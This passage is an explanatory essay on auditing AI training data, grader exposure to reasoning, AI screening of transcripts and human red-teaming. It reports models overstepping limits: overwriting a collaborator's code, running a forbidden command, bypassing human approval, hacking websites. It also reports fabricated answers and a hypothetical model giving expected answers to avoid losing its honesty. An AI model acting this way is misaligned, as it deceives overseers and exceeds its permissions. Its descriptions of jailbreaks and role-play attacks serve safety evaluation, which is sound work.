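| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% | 213 |
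| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% | about 1,100 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% | about 1,500 |

The August figures count episodes that Anthropic trained on, which may be why the Mythos Preview figure is lower than it was in April. They are also lower bounds, because Anthropic had more than once believed it had removed almost all the leaks and then found others.

The new figures weaken part of Mallen's argument. Mallen estimates that someone should have been able to notice the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and argues that catching it there could have protected Mythos Preview. But if only 0.2% of Opus 4.6's episodes were affected, an audit of 100 episodes would have missed the error about four times out of five. An audit of Mythos Preview's own training would still almost certainly have found it.

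A larger audit would have been practical, though, because the question is narrow. Someone who only has to look for reasoning in the grader's input might need 30 seconds per episode, or about 12 hours for 1,500 episodes. Judging whether the same episodes teach good values would take far longer.

### Automatic tests for known faults

Mallen also proposes a test that needs no reader. A program takes random episodes, changes only the reasoning, and checks whether the reward changes. Some graders score the same episode slightly differently each time, so the program has to look for differences larger than this variation. The test could miss an exposure if the grader saw the reasoning but ignored it. A more direct test would put a distinctive string into the reasoning and search the grader's input for it.

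One commenter on the post went further and called this kind of error a solved problem in software development. Engineers routinely write integration tests, which run automatically before a system goes into use and block it if a check fails. The commenter thought Anthropic's engineering and safety staff probably weren't talking to each other, so either nobody wrote the test or nobody enforced it.

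OpenAI's experience supports the commenter. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI had also let graders see the reasoning in some training runs. It discovered this when it scanned earlier runs with a system it had built to detect such exposure automatically. A program can check every episode, so it can find a problem even if it occurs in only 0.01% of them.

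Automatic checking also suits Anthropic's own target. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that new controls are meant to bring the leakage below 0.1% of episodes. By the rule of three, showing this with a random sample would take about 3,000 episodes with no exposures.

I think the commenter is right about this error, but an integration test only covers a fault that somebody has already imagined and can define exactly. People who read random samples can notice things that nobody thought to test for. Their time is better spent on that than on known faults, which programs can check.

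Neither method measures how much damage an exposure did. Another commenter argued that the reward in the affected tasks depended only on whether the model had completed them, so its reasoning was irrelevant. Others replied that a reward model may well give a model a lower score for stating that it intends to cheat, even when it mainly judges the result. Anthropic says the effect on Mythos Preview's reasoning is uncertain, and considers it plausible that there was some impact on the model's ability to keep secrets.

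### Faults that cluster

The exposed episodes in Mythos Preview's training came from three sub-domains: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. The 99.98% figure still holds if the auditor draws each episode independently and at random from the whole training run, because every draw then has an 8% chance of hitting an exposed episode, wherever those episodes are.

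Clustering does matter when the auditor takes episodes in batches, which is tempting because developers often store them that way. Suppose that 8% of equally sized environments have a fault, and that it affects every episode in them. An auditor who reads ten episodes from each of ten environments has really made only ten draws, and the chance of finding the fault is 57%. If all 100 episodes come from one environment, it is 8%. More generally, n items in batches of m are worth about

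n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

separate draws, where ρ measures how alike the items in a batch are, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for identical. Even with ρ at 0.2, 100 items in batches of ten are worth only about 36. Synthetic data is prone to this, because one badly worded instruction to the generator can put the same fault into every item written from it.

Stratified sampling, which sets a quota for each group (or stratum) of the data as Yao and colleagues did for question types, turns clustering to the auditor's advantage. Li and colleagues' dataset has twelve natural strata (four subject areas at three levels of difficulty), with between 1,031 and 4,542 pairs in each. A plain random sample of 100 would contain only three or four pairs from the smallest stratum on average. An auditor can instead take eight or nine from every stratum. The small strata are then overrepresented, so the overall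 defect rate has to weight each stratum's rate p_h by its share of the dataset:

p = Σ (N_h / N) × p_h.

Eight pairs still give little information about a single stratum. If a quarter of the stratum's pairs were bad, a sample of eight would contain no bad pairs about one time in ten. Reading 100 pairs from each of the twelve strata would give useful separate estimates, but reading all 1,200 would take roughly 700 hours.

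Stratification works much better when a fault affects all of a group or none of it. In a run with 500 environments, reading 500 episodes, one from each environment, would find every environment whose reward code always exposed the reasoning, however small its share of training.

It can also help with faults that affect only part of a group, if the auditor chooses the groups well. The smaller error in Opus 4.6 occurred only when a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse, and it was more common late in training. Suppose such requests made up one episode in a thousand and the error affected a tenth of them, or 0.01% of all episodes. A random sample of all episodes would need to include about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of catching the error at least once, while a random sample of only these requests would need about 30.

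It is hard to know in advance which group to pick, but one reasonable guide is how much harm a fault there could do. Mallen suggests directing some audits at the parts of training that influence the model most, such as the end. Requests related to misuse would be another obvious choice.

### Many rare faults

The overall defect rate doesn't show how many different faults cause it. Suppose 1% of the items in a large dataset are bad, and all of them share one fault. A reader of 300 items has a 95% chance of seeing that fault, and correcting its cause removes the whole 1%.

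In the second case, a hundred unrelated faults each affect 0.01% of items. A reader of 300 items will again find about three bad ones, but they will probably have three different faults, leaving 97 undiscovered. Correcting those three lowers the defect rate from 1% to 0.97%. The reader would need about 6,900 items to find half of the faults, and about 76,000 for a 95% chance of finding them all. Reading 76,000 items at 36 minutes each would take more than 45,000 hours.

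The sample itself gives a clue to which dataset the reader has. Alan Turing and I. J. Good showed that the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the sample size n, estimates the chance that the next item will be of a kind not yet seen. A fault with frequency q turns up exactly once in n items with probability nq(1 − q)^(n−1). Dividing by n leaves q(1 − q)^(n−1), which is almost exactly the fault's frequency multiplied by the chance that the reader has missed it so far. Adding this up over all faults gives the share of items with undiscovered faults.

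If three bad items in 300 have three different faults, the estimated share of items with a fault not yet seen is 3/300, or 1%. That equals the entire defect rate, so the reader has found almost none of what is wrong. If all three have the same fault, the estimate is zero, but it is very rough with so few bad items.

When a dataset grows by adding more of the same kinds of examples, the number of kinds of fault stays the same, and the old sample size is still enough. But developers often enlarge synthetic datasets to cover new subjects, tools and situations, and each addition can bring new kinds of fault. The overall defect rate may stay at 1% and be as easy to estimate as before, but reviewers have to read more and more examples to find each kind of fault.

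## AI screening that decides what people read

A model can read 76,000 long items to look for every fault in a dataset, but no person will. Developers therefore have models go through most of the material. People then read what the models flag or summarise, and rarely see what the models leave out.

Anthropic uses AI screening to monitor its own staff's use of its models, according to the August 2026 Risk Report as thezvi quotes it. Claude models read a large share of the records, a second stage removes likely false alarms and summarises the rest in layers, and researchers read only about 50 records a week. The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but it also discards real problems, and in two cases it discarded most of them.

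The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a larger search, for models that had reached the open internet. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, under 2% of the total. At a minute each, they would take a person 153,000 hours to read. Anthropic used its own models and interpretability tools to work out what had happened.

### What surfaced in Claude Sonnet 5's training

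Anthropic applied the method to training transcripts before it released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. Researchers sampled several tens of thousands of transcripts from across much of the model's reinforcement learning. Other Claude models summarised these recursively, first in batches and then by summarising the summaries, until the result was short enough for a person to read. The researchers also explored some of the material ad hoc.

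Anthropic reports that the most notable finding was a huge increase in "glitchy" passages in the model's private reasoning, such as a Chinese character in the middle of an English sentence. Sonnet 5 also made up missing information more often. In one transcript, a user asked for the price of three water heaters from a catalogue the model could not open, and told it to reply with only the figure. In its reasoning, the model called its estimates speculation, but it answered $8,400. In other transcripts it repeated the same work, such as counting the edges of a graph over and over.

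The review also found individual cases of worse conduct. Sonnet 5 overwrote a collaborator's code fix without asking because it thought the commits weren't "real". Its instructions forbade "arbitrary" use of a command, but it ran the command anyway, reading "arbitrary" as leaving some leeway. On one problem, it weighed a rigorous answer against the one the author had probably intended, and chose 300 as the safest bet. Anthropic saw no clear case of deceptive or highly surprising action that wasn't at least roughly aimed at solving the task.

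Anthropic does not say how many of these training transcripts people read. For the whole alignment assessment, which included many other tests, it says experts reviewed "hundreds" of transcripts. Even if 500 of those had come from a training sample of 50,000, people would have read only 1% of the sample.

Layered summaries preserve common behaviour but tend to lose rare behaviour. Suppose each summary covers 20 transcripts or 20 lower summaries, and an oddity that appears in only one of the 20 has an even chance of being included. Reducing 50,000 transcripts to one summary takes four layers, so a single odd transcript has a 1 in 16 chance of reaching the top. A glitch that occurs in one in ten transcripts appears in most batches and will almost certainly reach the top.

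A single transcript can matter a great deal. Suppose that during training a model reasons that giving the expected answer, instead of the one it believes is right, would keep training from removing its honesty. It appears to dismiss the idea but gives the expected answer anyway. A summary saying that the model considered the idea and dismissed it would be accurate, but it would leave out the mismatch between the model's reasoning and its answer, which is the reason to look further.

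People who tried early versions of Sonnet 5 noticed some of the same things as the transcript review, including the sudden changes of language. They also complained that the model was preachy, hedged too much, and had a cooler tone than Sonnet 4.6 in personal conversations. Anthropic does not list these three complaints among its findings from the transcripts. The summarising models may have missed them, or the training tasks may have included few personal conversations.

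### The review of 133 million contractor exchanges

The setting that kept Anthropic's bioweapon filters from running on contractors' conversations also switched off the logging, so suspicious exchanges could only be found by going back to the raw text. Anthropic used Sonnet 5 to screen every human turn from the eleven affected months for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and The Next Web breaks these down by origin.

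| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None mentioned |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

If the 30 red-teaming transcripts were among the 1,197 flagged, staff read 92 flagged transcripts, or about 8%. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served legitimate or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

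It made sense to read all 62 transcripts that had no obvious innocent explanation. But Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's questions would have looked like everyone else's in the red-teaming group. A check of 30 of the 378 transcripts found no misuse, but at 95% confidence, up to about 34 of the 378 could still have been misuse.

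The Next Web does not mention anyone reading exchanges that Sonnet 5 did not flag. The reassurance therefore depends heavily on the share of harmful exchanges the model caught. Reading a random sample of the unflagged exchanges would hardly have settled this. Even if all 3,000 exchanges in a sample were harmless, that would only show that the rate of harmful ones was below about 0.1%, which still allows for as many as 133,000 harmful exchanges.

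Red-teaming is a better test when the harm is this rare. If the records identify exercises in which people deliberately obtained harmful biological content, staff could check how many of those transcripts Sonnet 5 flagged. A model that missed a third of them would probably have missed some real misuse too. Staff could also read the exchanges that came closest to being flagged, which are more likely to contain misuse than exchanges picked at random.

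### Why the unflagged items need readers

Reading random samples works much better for ordinary defects in training data, which are more common. Suppose a judge model flags 3% of a million items, and people reading random samples find defects in 60% of the flagged items and 2% of the unflagged ones. There would then be about 19,400 defective items among the unflagged ones, compared with about 18,000 among the flagged ones.

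| | Items | Defective items | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30,000 | 18,000 | 60% |
| Unflagged | 970,000 | 19,400 | 2% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 37,400 | 3.74% |

Anyone who reads only flagged items will learn that 60% of the judge's flags are correct, but not that it misses 52% of the defects. The unflagged items have a low defect rate, but they contain more defects in total because there are 32 times as many of them.

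Reading a random sample of 300 unflagged items would be enough to discover this. The sample would contain six defects on average, and a reader who found six could estimate that there are between about 9,000 and 42,000 defects among all the unflagged items.

Without such a sample, the data can look better than it is. A developer might delete the 30,000 flagged items and have the generator write replacements until the judge accepts them. The judge would then flag nothing in the dataset, but people would still reject about 20,000 of its million items.

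Developers also leave some outputs unread because they assume in advance that those outputs contain no problems. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use skips steps in which the model uses no tools, on the theory that these steps cannot be dangerous. Thezvi objects that a monitoring system should never exempt any output completely, and suggests giving every output a small random chance of being checked.

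Thezvi also points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. A model reviewer may well leave out a problem that nobody has told it to look for, even if it would recognise the problem when asked.

### Combining a judge's scores with human readings

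A human sample can correct the judge's estimate as well as test it. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. Let f be the judge's score for an item (1 if flagged and 0 if not) and y a person's verdict (1 if defective and 0 if not). The judge scores all N items, and people read n of them, chosen at random from the whole dataset. The estimated defect rate is

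(1/N) Σ f_i + (1/n) Σ (y_j − f_j).

The first term is the judge's average score, and the second is the average difference between the person and the judge on the items both have read. In the example, the judge's average is 3%. In 1,000 random items, people would find about 19.4 defects that the judge missed and 12 false alarms. The difference is 7.4 items, or 0.74%, and adding it to the judge's 3% gives the correct estimate of 3.74%.

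The correction removes the judge's bias, however bad the judge is, but only if people read a random sample of all items. If they read only flagged items, the average difference is −40% and the formula gives a defect rate of −37%.

Whether the method saves labour depends on how well the judge agrees with people. When N is very large, the variance of the estimate is about Var(y − f)/n, compared with Var(y)/n for a human sample alone. The method therefore needs fewer readings if Var(y − f) is smaller than Var(y). For a judge that only flags or passes items, this reduces to

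(defect rate of flagged items) − (defect rate of unflagged items) > 0.5.

The difference in the example is 0.58, so the judge barely helps. The table gives the number of human readings needed to match the precision of 1,000 random readings without a judge.

| Method | Readings needed |
|---|---|
| Estimator with scores of 1 and 0 | 871 |
| Same judge, with scores of 0.6 for flagged and 0.02 for unflagged items | 728 |
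| Separate samples of flagged and unflagged items, in the best proportion | 629 |
| A better judge, which catches 90% of defects and is right in 90% of its flags | 208 |

The second row replaces each flag with the probability that the item is defective. A developer must first estimate those probabilities from some human readings, but the method then works with a judge of almost any quality. With raw scores, a poor judge is worse than using no judge. One that flagged 3% of items at random would raise the number of readings from 1,000 to about 1,800.

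The best split in the third row is about nine unflagged items for every flagged one, because most of the uncertainty about the total comes from the much larger unflagged pile. Anthropic's staff divided their reading in nearly the reverse proportion in the contractor review. A team that wants examples of defects to repair would do better to read mostly flagged items, since 100 flagged items contain about 60 defects and 100 unflagged items contain about two.

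Prediction-powered inference estimates the number of defects but does not locate the 19,400 that the judge missed. It also treats the human verdicts as correct, so the estimate leaves out any defects that readers overlook.

### Screening data by its expected effect

So far the judge has checked items for visible faults, as a human reader would. But training data can transmit traits that nobody can see in the text, so researchers have tried to predict how training on the data would change a model.

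Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to derive a vector for a trait, such as sycophancy (insincere flattery), from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. An automated pipeline generates prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases. Adding this vector to the model's activations made the model display the trait, which suggests that the vector helps to cause the behaviour.

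To screen a training example, the method compares the answer in the data, y, with the answer y′ that the model would have given to the same prompt x. If a stands for the average activations over an answer and v has length 1, the score is

[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v.

A high score means the example would pull the model towards the trait. The researchers scored conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real exchanges with chatbots, and trained models on the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring and randomly chosen ones. The highest-scoring examples for sycophancy produced the most sycophantic models, and the lowest-scoring ones usually had the reverse effect. The pattern remained after a judge model removed every example that openly showed the trait.

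Some of the high-scoring examples would not have bothered a reader. Requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions encouraged the model to make things up. The second effect makes sense once someone points it out, because an assistant that answers a vague question without asking for clarification has to guess. But the method can only score traits that somebody has named, it needs access to the model's internals, and Anthropic demonstrated it on two small open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

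In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to make such predictions without looking inside the model. Given a model, a dataset and a type of failure such as deception, a forecaster estimates the probability that training on the data will make the failure meaningfully more common. They built a benchmark of over 5,000 of these forecasting questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure. To find the answers, they trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each type of failure. Each question had one misaligned option.

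Their best forecaster begins with something like a spot-check. GPT-5 searches a dataset of 1,000 examples, reads 100 to 200 of them, and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. A reader model then scores how coherently the data pushes towards the failure in question and how strongly it pushes towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical model combines these two scores with how often that type of failure emerged in other training runs and how often the target model already shows it.

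Chen and colleagues measured the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a case where the failure emerged receives a higher forecast than a case where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. Their forecaster scored 0.801 on models and datasets it had not seen, while frontier models that read 100 examples and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A frontier model that received the same four signals as the forecaster scored 0.785, but its probabilities were less accurate. Models scored 0.448, worse than chance, when they forecast the effects of their own training.

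A score of 0.801 is useful for deciding which datasets to inspect first, but isn't enough to approve one. The forecaster was 69.7% accurate on a test with equal numbers of failures and non-failures. If it is equally accurate on both, and 22% of cases fail, as in the original test set, about one in nine of the cases it passes would still fail.

The forecasts also helped filter data. When Chen and colleagues gave a classifier the forecaster's signals, it more accurately removed bad examples from a mixture of harmless answers, sycophantic business advice and deliberately poor code. Without the signals, it tended to miss the poor code. On 1,000 examples from UltraChat, a real post-training dataset, filtering with the forecasts led to the least misalignment on the multiple-choice test for all four models, though it tied for least on one. But it did not consistently beat deleting the same number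 of examples at random.

The benefit was also unclear when an automated auditor held conversations with one of the trained models, GPT-4.1. Training on the unfiltered data raised the misalignment score by 0.13, and training on the data filtered with forecasts raised it by 0.09, a difference within the margin of error. All these results come from supervised training on small datasets, so they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning or datasets of millions of items.

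### When the models share a blind spot

A developer might hope to catch what one model misses by adding a second. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same things. If each model misses a share m of the defects, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both will miss

m² + ρm(1 − m).

The judge in the worked example misses 52% of defects. Adding a second model with the same miss rate would reduce this to 27% if the two models' errors were independent, and to 42% if the correlation between their errors (ρ) were 0.6. If ρ were 1, the miss rate would stay at 52%.

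Models from one family may miss the same things because they share much of their training data and their principles. In the Sonnet 5 review, Claude models summarised the behaviour of another Claude model. If Claude misread a trait and so wrote quarrelsome answers and ranked them highly, a Claude summariser might describe those answers as candid. Then no step would flag them for a person to read.

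Anthropic ran into a mild form of this dependence when it asked Claude to check the draft of its Sonnet 5 alignment assessment against internal discussions. Claude found its own reviews of earlier assessments in the company's Slack channels, and by default it wrote a very similar review instead of starting afresh. Anthropic had to tell it to avoid the earlier reviews.

Reviewers from the same model family can still be critical. Claude pointed out two internally known problems that the Sonnet 5 draft did not fully reflect, including the model's habit of taking shortcuts around human approval. Claude also called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" in its review of the August Risk Report, according to The Next Web. But in both cases, Claude could compare a document with other evidence. A model has more trouble noticing a habit it shares with the model it is reviewing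 when nothing in front of it contradicts that habit.

Using a model from another developer should make shared errors less likely, but it doesn't rule them out. Chen and colleagues used different models to write and verify their harmless control data, to limit the bias of any one model. Yet they found harmful examples that both OpenAI's filter for training data and a separate classifier had missed.

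Human readings can show whether a second model is worth adding. If 2% of the items that the first judge didn't flag are defective, people who read 2,000 of them will find about 40 defects. The developer can then run the second model on the same 2,000 items. If it flags 30 of the 40 with few false alarms, it is worth running on the whole dataset. If it flags only four, it misses mostly the same defects as the first judge, and a third model from the same family probably will too.

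## How human red-teaming produces findings

Red-teamers can find faults that judge models and random samples miss, because they test the trained model itself. When they make it fail, they write up a finding with the input, the output, and a judgment of what was wrong.

### From crowdworkers to specialists

Researchers had used crowdworkers to provoke chatbots into offensive answers before Anthropic did, and an earlier public collection had about 5,000 conversations. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who carried out 38,961 attacks on models of several sizes.

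The workers' task was to make an AI assistant behave badly and say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They chose their own topics and wrote a plan before each conversation, which usually lasted one to four turns. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their success from 0 to 4. Ganguli and colleagues did not define "harmful" because they considered it complex and subjective, so the preference model that Anthropic trained on the workers' choices reflected the workers' own sense of harm.

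About 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Anthropic paid most of them per set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused a template and changed a word or two each time. Others asked for instructions for making weapons or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure these workers could tell whether the answers would work.

Developers have since turned to people with more specific knowledge. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them. For ChatGPT agent in 2025, 16 researchers with PhDs had 40 hours to test the system. OpenAI's red-teaming network submitted 110 attacks, and 16 of them exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds.

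OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreak testing by four private red-teaming organisations. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse.) OpenAI had worked with these organisations before, so their testers already knew its policies and safeguards. The card doesn't include the number of testers or the hours they worked, although OpenAI estimates that one part of the automated testing used 200,000 GPU-hours.

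Crowds still do some of the red-teaming, and Anthropic's 133 million contractor exchanges included red-teaming exercises. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announces an alliance, launched in July 2026, that includes 18 university labs and a network of specialists in particular languages, regions and kinds of attack. The labs receive unrestricted gifts for independent research, and NYU's was $25,000 (NYU, 2026). Microsoft doesn't explain how the specialists' findings will affect training.

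### Planning a campaign

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how OpenAI plans a red-teaming campaign. Staff begin with open questions about the model and with threat models, which describe who might harm whom, and how. They use these to choose testers. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, experience with misinformation and bias mattered more. Staff usually set the first priorities because they know what the model is likely to be good at, and the outside testers then narrow or widen them.

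OpenAI also has to decide which version of the model to give the testers.

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What it can do before it learns to refuse | Later training may make the findings obsolete |
| Model with some safeguards | Whether its refusals hold | Other protections are missing |
| Nearly finished system | Whether the protections work together | Account bans and other enforcement may be missing |
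| Released product | What users actually face | Users already have it |

The first two are the most useful for post-training, since there is still time to change the data. The instructions and the interface also affect what testers find. Testers with an ordinary chat window and an open brief will explore, while testers filling in a form with set questions produce more uniform records and probably fewer surprises.

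Microsoft used an internal team of this kind to test Phi-3, a family of small language models. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the company set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for traditional security flaws. By the time of Phi-3, the team also tested for harmful content. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) explains that the team worked independently of the people who did the safety training. Its harm categories came from a company-wide standard and did not necessarily match those in the training data. This separation is valuable because people who overlooked a subject when assembling the data would probably overlook it again when writing the tests.

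The team planned its attacks around two imagined adversaries. The "low-skilled" one asks for harmful content directly, as an ordinary user might. The "intermediate" one uses well-known methods to get around the safeguards. The team tested both approaches in single messages and in longer conversations, and ran the same tests on comparable models from other developers.

Much of this was automated with the team's software, PyRIT, which generated and altered prompts, scored the answers, and could use GPT-4 to conduct whole conversations. People checked the scores and corrected them where necessary. They also conducted some of the intermediate adversary's longer conversations by hand. Microsoft used the findings to decide what further safety training the models needed.

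### What the testers know

The original Phi-3 tests were in English. When Microsoft released the multilingual Phi-3.5 models, it had fluent speakers test one of them by hand in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. They translated the same prompts into each language, so that any difference in the answers would come from the language rather than the request.

The model behaved similarly in all four languages. It refused slightly more often in English but did not produce significantly more harmful content in the others. Role-play over several turns worked against it in all of them. The speakers also noticed that it often refused in English when the request was in another language. These refusals would count as successes in a harm score, but a Dutch speaker might not consider a refusal in English a success. Microsoft did not extensively test languages with less training data, and it warned that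 safety training in English may carry over less well to them.

Specialist knowledge matters for similar reasons. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that Microsoft thinks language models can judge whether an answer contains hate speech but are less reliable in medicine, science and cybersecurity. People without training in these fields are unreliable there too. Ahmad and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because testers will need to know more to judge more capable models' answers.

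A list of harms can also limit what people look for or record. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers label a sample of attacks with up to two of 20 topics, and "Other" was a common choice. But the crowd missed whole subjects when given only a few example topics and otherwise open instructions. Nobody in the dataset asked the models to write harmful code, although the models had trained partly on code. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, using a list to cover known harms and free exploration to find new ones.

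### Judging a conversation

People often disagree about whether an attack has worked. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 attacks on the same scale the attackers had used. Corrected for chance, agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings counted only as success or failure, and to 0.55 when the attacker's rating was left out. Part of the disagreement was therefore between attackers and reviewers.

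Automated judges can disagree about how often attacks succeed. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 answers from two open models under attack. One of the researchers also labelled every answer by hand and found attack success rates of 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evaluators' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of them disagreed about which model was more vulnerable.

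Some of the disagreement came from plain errors, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned bombs, and some came from different ideas of harm. Asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. The model had more or less complied, but it is hard to see who would be harmed. Wan and colleagues therefore distinguish between complying with a request and producing something that could cause harm. Their rule depended on the subject. A response about weapons or hacking counted as harmful if it gave the steps, while fake news also had to be plausible. They found that even with a written rule, an annotator may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country without realizing it is false.

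Scale AI, which red-teams models for developers and governments, tries to reduce such disagreements by having graders score the request and the answer separately. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the method. Graders first score how harmful the request is, before they see the answer, because a harmless answer would make the request look innocent and a dangerous one would make it look malicious. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply.

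The two scores together determine the severity. If a model writes a working scanner for security flaws, the finding is medium severity if the user wanted to check their own code and critical if the user named a target. Graders judge the conversation as a whole, because several harmless-looking answers can add up to a harmful tool. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

### Turning a transcript into a finding

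OpenAI usually asks its testers to document their results in a set format. According to Ahmad and colleagues, common elements are:

- the prompt and answer, or the whole conversation
- the category of harm
- a risk level
- the reasons for that level, and any context a reader needs to understand the problem.

A developer also needs the exact version of the model, its settings, and the number of attempts, since a model can refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. For Astra, OpenAI asked testers to submit every step of each attack so its staff could reproduce it.

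Reproducing attacks also helps to identify duplicates. The crowdworkers who changed one word in a template produced many records of what may have been a single weakness. Ganguli and colleagues mapped their whole dataset by similarity of meaning and found clusters, including one of 916 attempts to obtain personal information. But similarity doesn't reliably identify duplicates, because very different conversations may exploit the same weakness and similar ones may work for different reasons. It makes more sense to merge findings that the same correction would fix, and the developer can keep the variants to test that correction.

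The severity of a jailbreak depends partly on how widely it works. With Astra, OpenAI first measured how much more forbidden behaviour a jailbreak produced. It then measured whether the jailbroken model remained capable, because a jailbreak that makes a model obey but ruins its ability to program is of little use to an attacker.

OpenAI's staff then decide whether an existing policy covers each finding and whether the model broke it. Sometimes no policy applies. In tests of GPT-4o's speech feature, for example, the model occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. This raised a risk of fraud, but it was also not how the assistant should sound, regardless of any harm. Ahmad and colleagues write that in such cases the company must choose whether to create a policy or change the behaviour it wants from the model.

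### Why success rates don't show how often users meet a failure

Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. This doesn't mean that the models misbehaved in 35% of ordinary conversations. If f(x) is the chance that the model fails in a conversation of type x, and w(x) is the share of conversations of that type, the overall failure rate is

Σ w(x) f(x).

Users and red-teamers talk to the same model, so f is the same for both. But red-teamers choose conversations in which they expect f to be high, so their w is very different from that of users.

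Suppose red-teamers report two weaknesses. One kind of request makes the model fail 30% of the time, but only one user conversation in 100,000 contains such a request. Another makes it fail only 5% of the time but appears in one conversation in 100. In 100 million conversations, the first weakness would cause 300 failures and the second 50,000, even though the red team's success rate was higher for the first. To estimate how often users meet each failure, the developer has to measure how common such requests are in real traffic. The 300 failures could still be the more urgent problem if they involve help with weapons.

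Microsoft notes that the percentages from its Phi-3 red team are inflated because the team wrote its prompts to elicit harmful answers. OpenAI warns that error rates on the difficult conversations it uses to test Astra do not represent average traffic.

Success rates are also hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that each rate estimates an underlying quantity, and that two rates are comparable only if those quantities are. The quantity depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the testers try, and the conditions of the attack, including the number of attempts. For example, Ganguli and colleagues' workers saw two answers per turn, so a four-turn conversation gave them eight chances to get a harmful answer. If each answer independently had a 10% chance of being harmful, 57% of such conversations would contain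 at least one.

An attack's average success rate over many requests isn't enough to predict the result of repeated attempts. Suppose one model fails 10% of the time on every request, and another always fails on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest. The attack's success rate on the first attempt is 10% for both. After ten attempts per request, the attack has succeeded at least once on about 65% of requests to the first model, but still only 10% of requests to the second.

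Old attacks also make new models look better. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models had designed to defeat earlier GPT models. On high-risk biology requests, Astra refused 97.3% of the time and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8%. Half the attacks came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so familiarity with the attacks doesn't fully explain the improvement. But nobody had selected any of the attacks for success against Astra, and the gap would probably be smaller if each model faced attacks newly designed for it.

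### When testers find nothing

None of the four organisations that tested Astra found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The rule of three doesn't give an upper bound on the failure rate here, because the attempts were not a random sample. The result depends on how long and how skilfully the testers searched.

A simple model shows how much the time matters. Suppose that a team has the same chance of discovering a weakness in every hour of work, and would need τ hours on average. The chance that it finds nothing in T hours is

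e^(−T/τ).

If 16 people work for 40 hours each, or 640 hours in total, they will almost certainly find a weakness that takes 100 hours to find on average. They have a 73% chance of missing one that takes 2,000 hours. After release, attackers who spend 20,000 hours between them will almost certainly find it if they are as skilled as the testers. In practice, 16 people who share the same training and ideas don't search independently, so the second half of their hours will probably yield fewer findings than the first.

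Ganguli and colleagues' experiment shows that effort can't fully replace skill or a fresh idea. When the researchers informally tested the models themselves, they found successful types of attack that were absent from the crowd's 38,961 attempts. In one, the tester asked the model to play a malevolent character, and it did.

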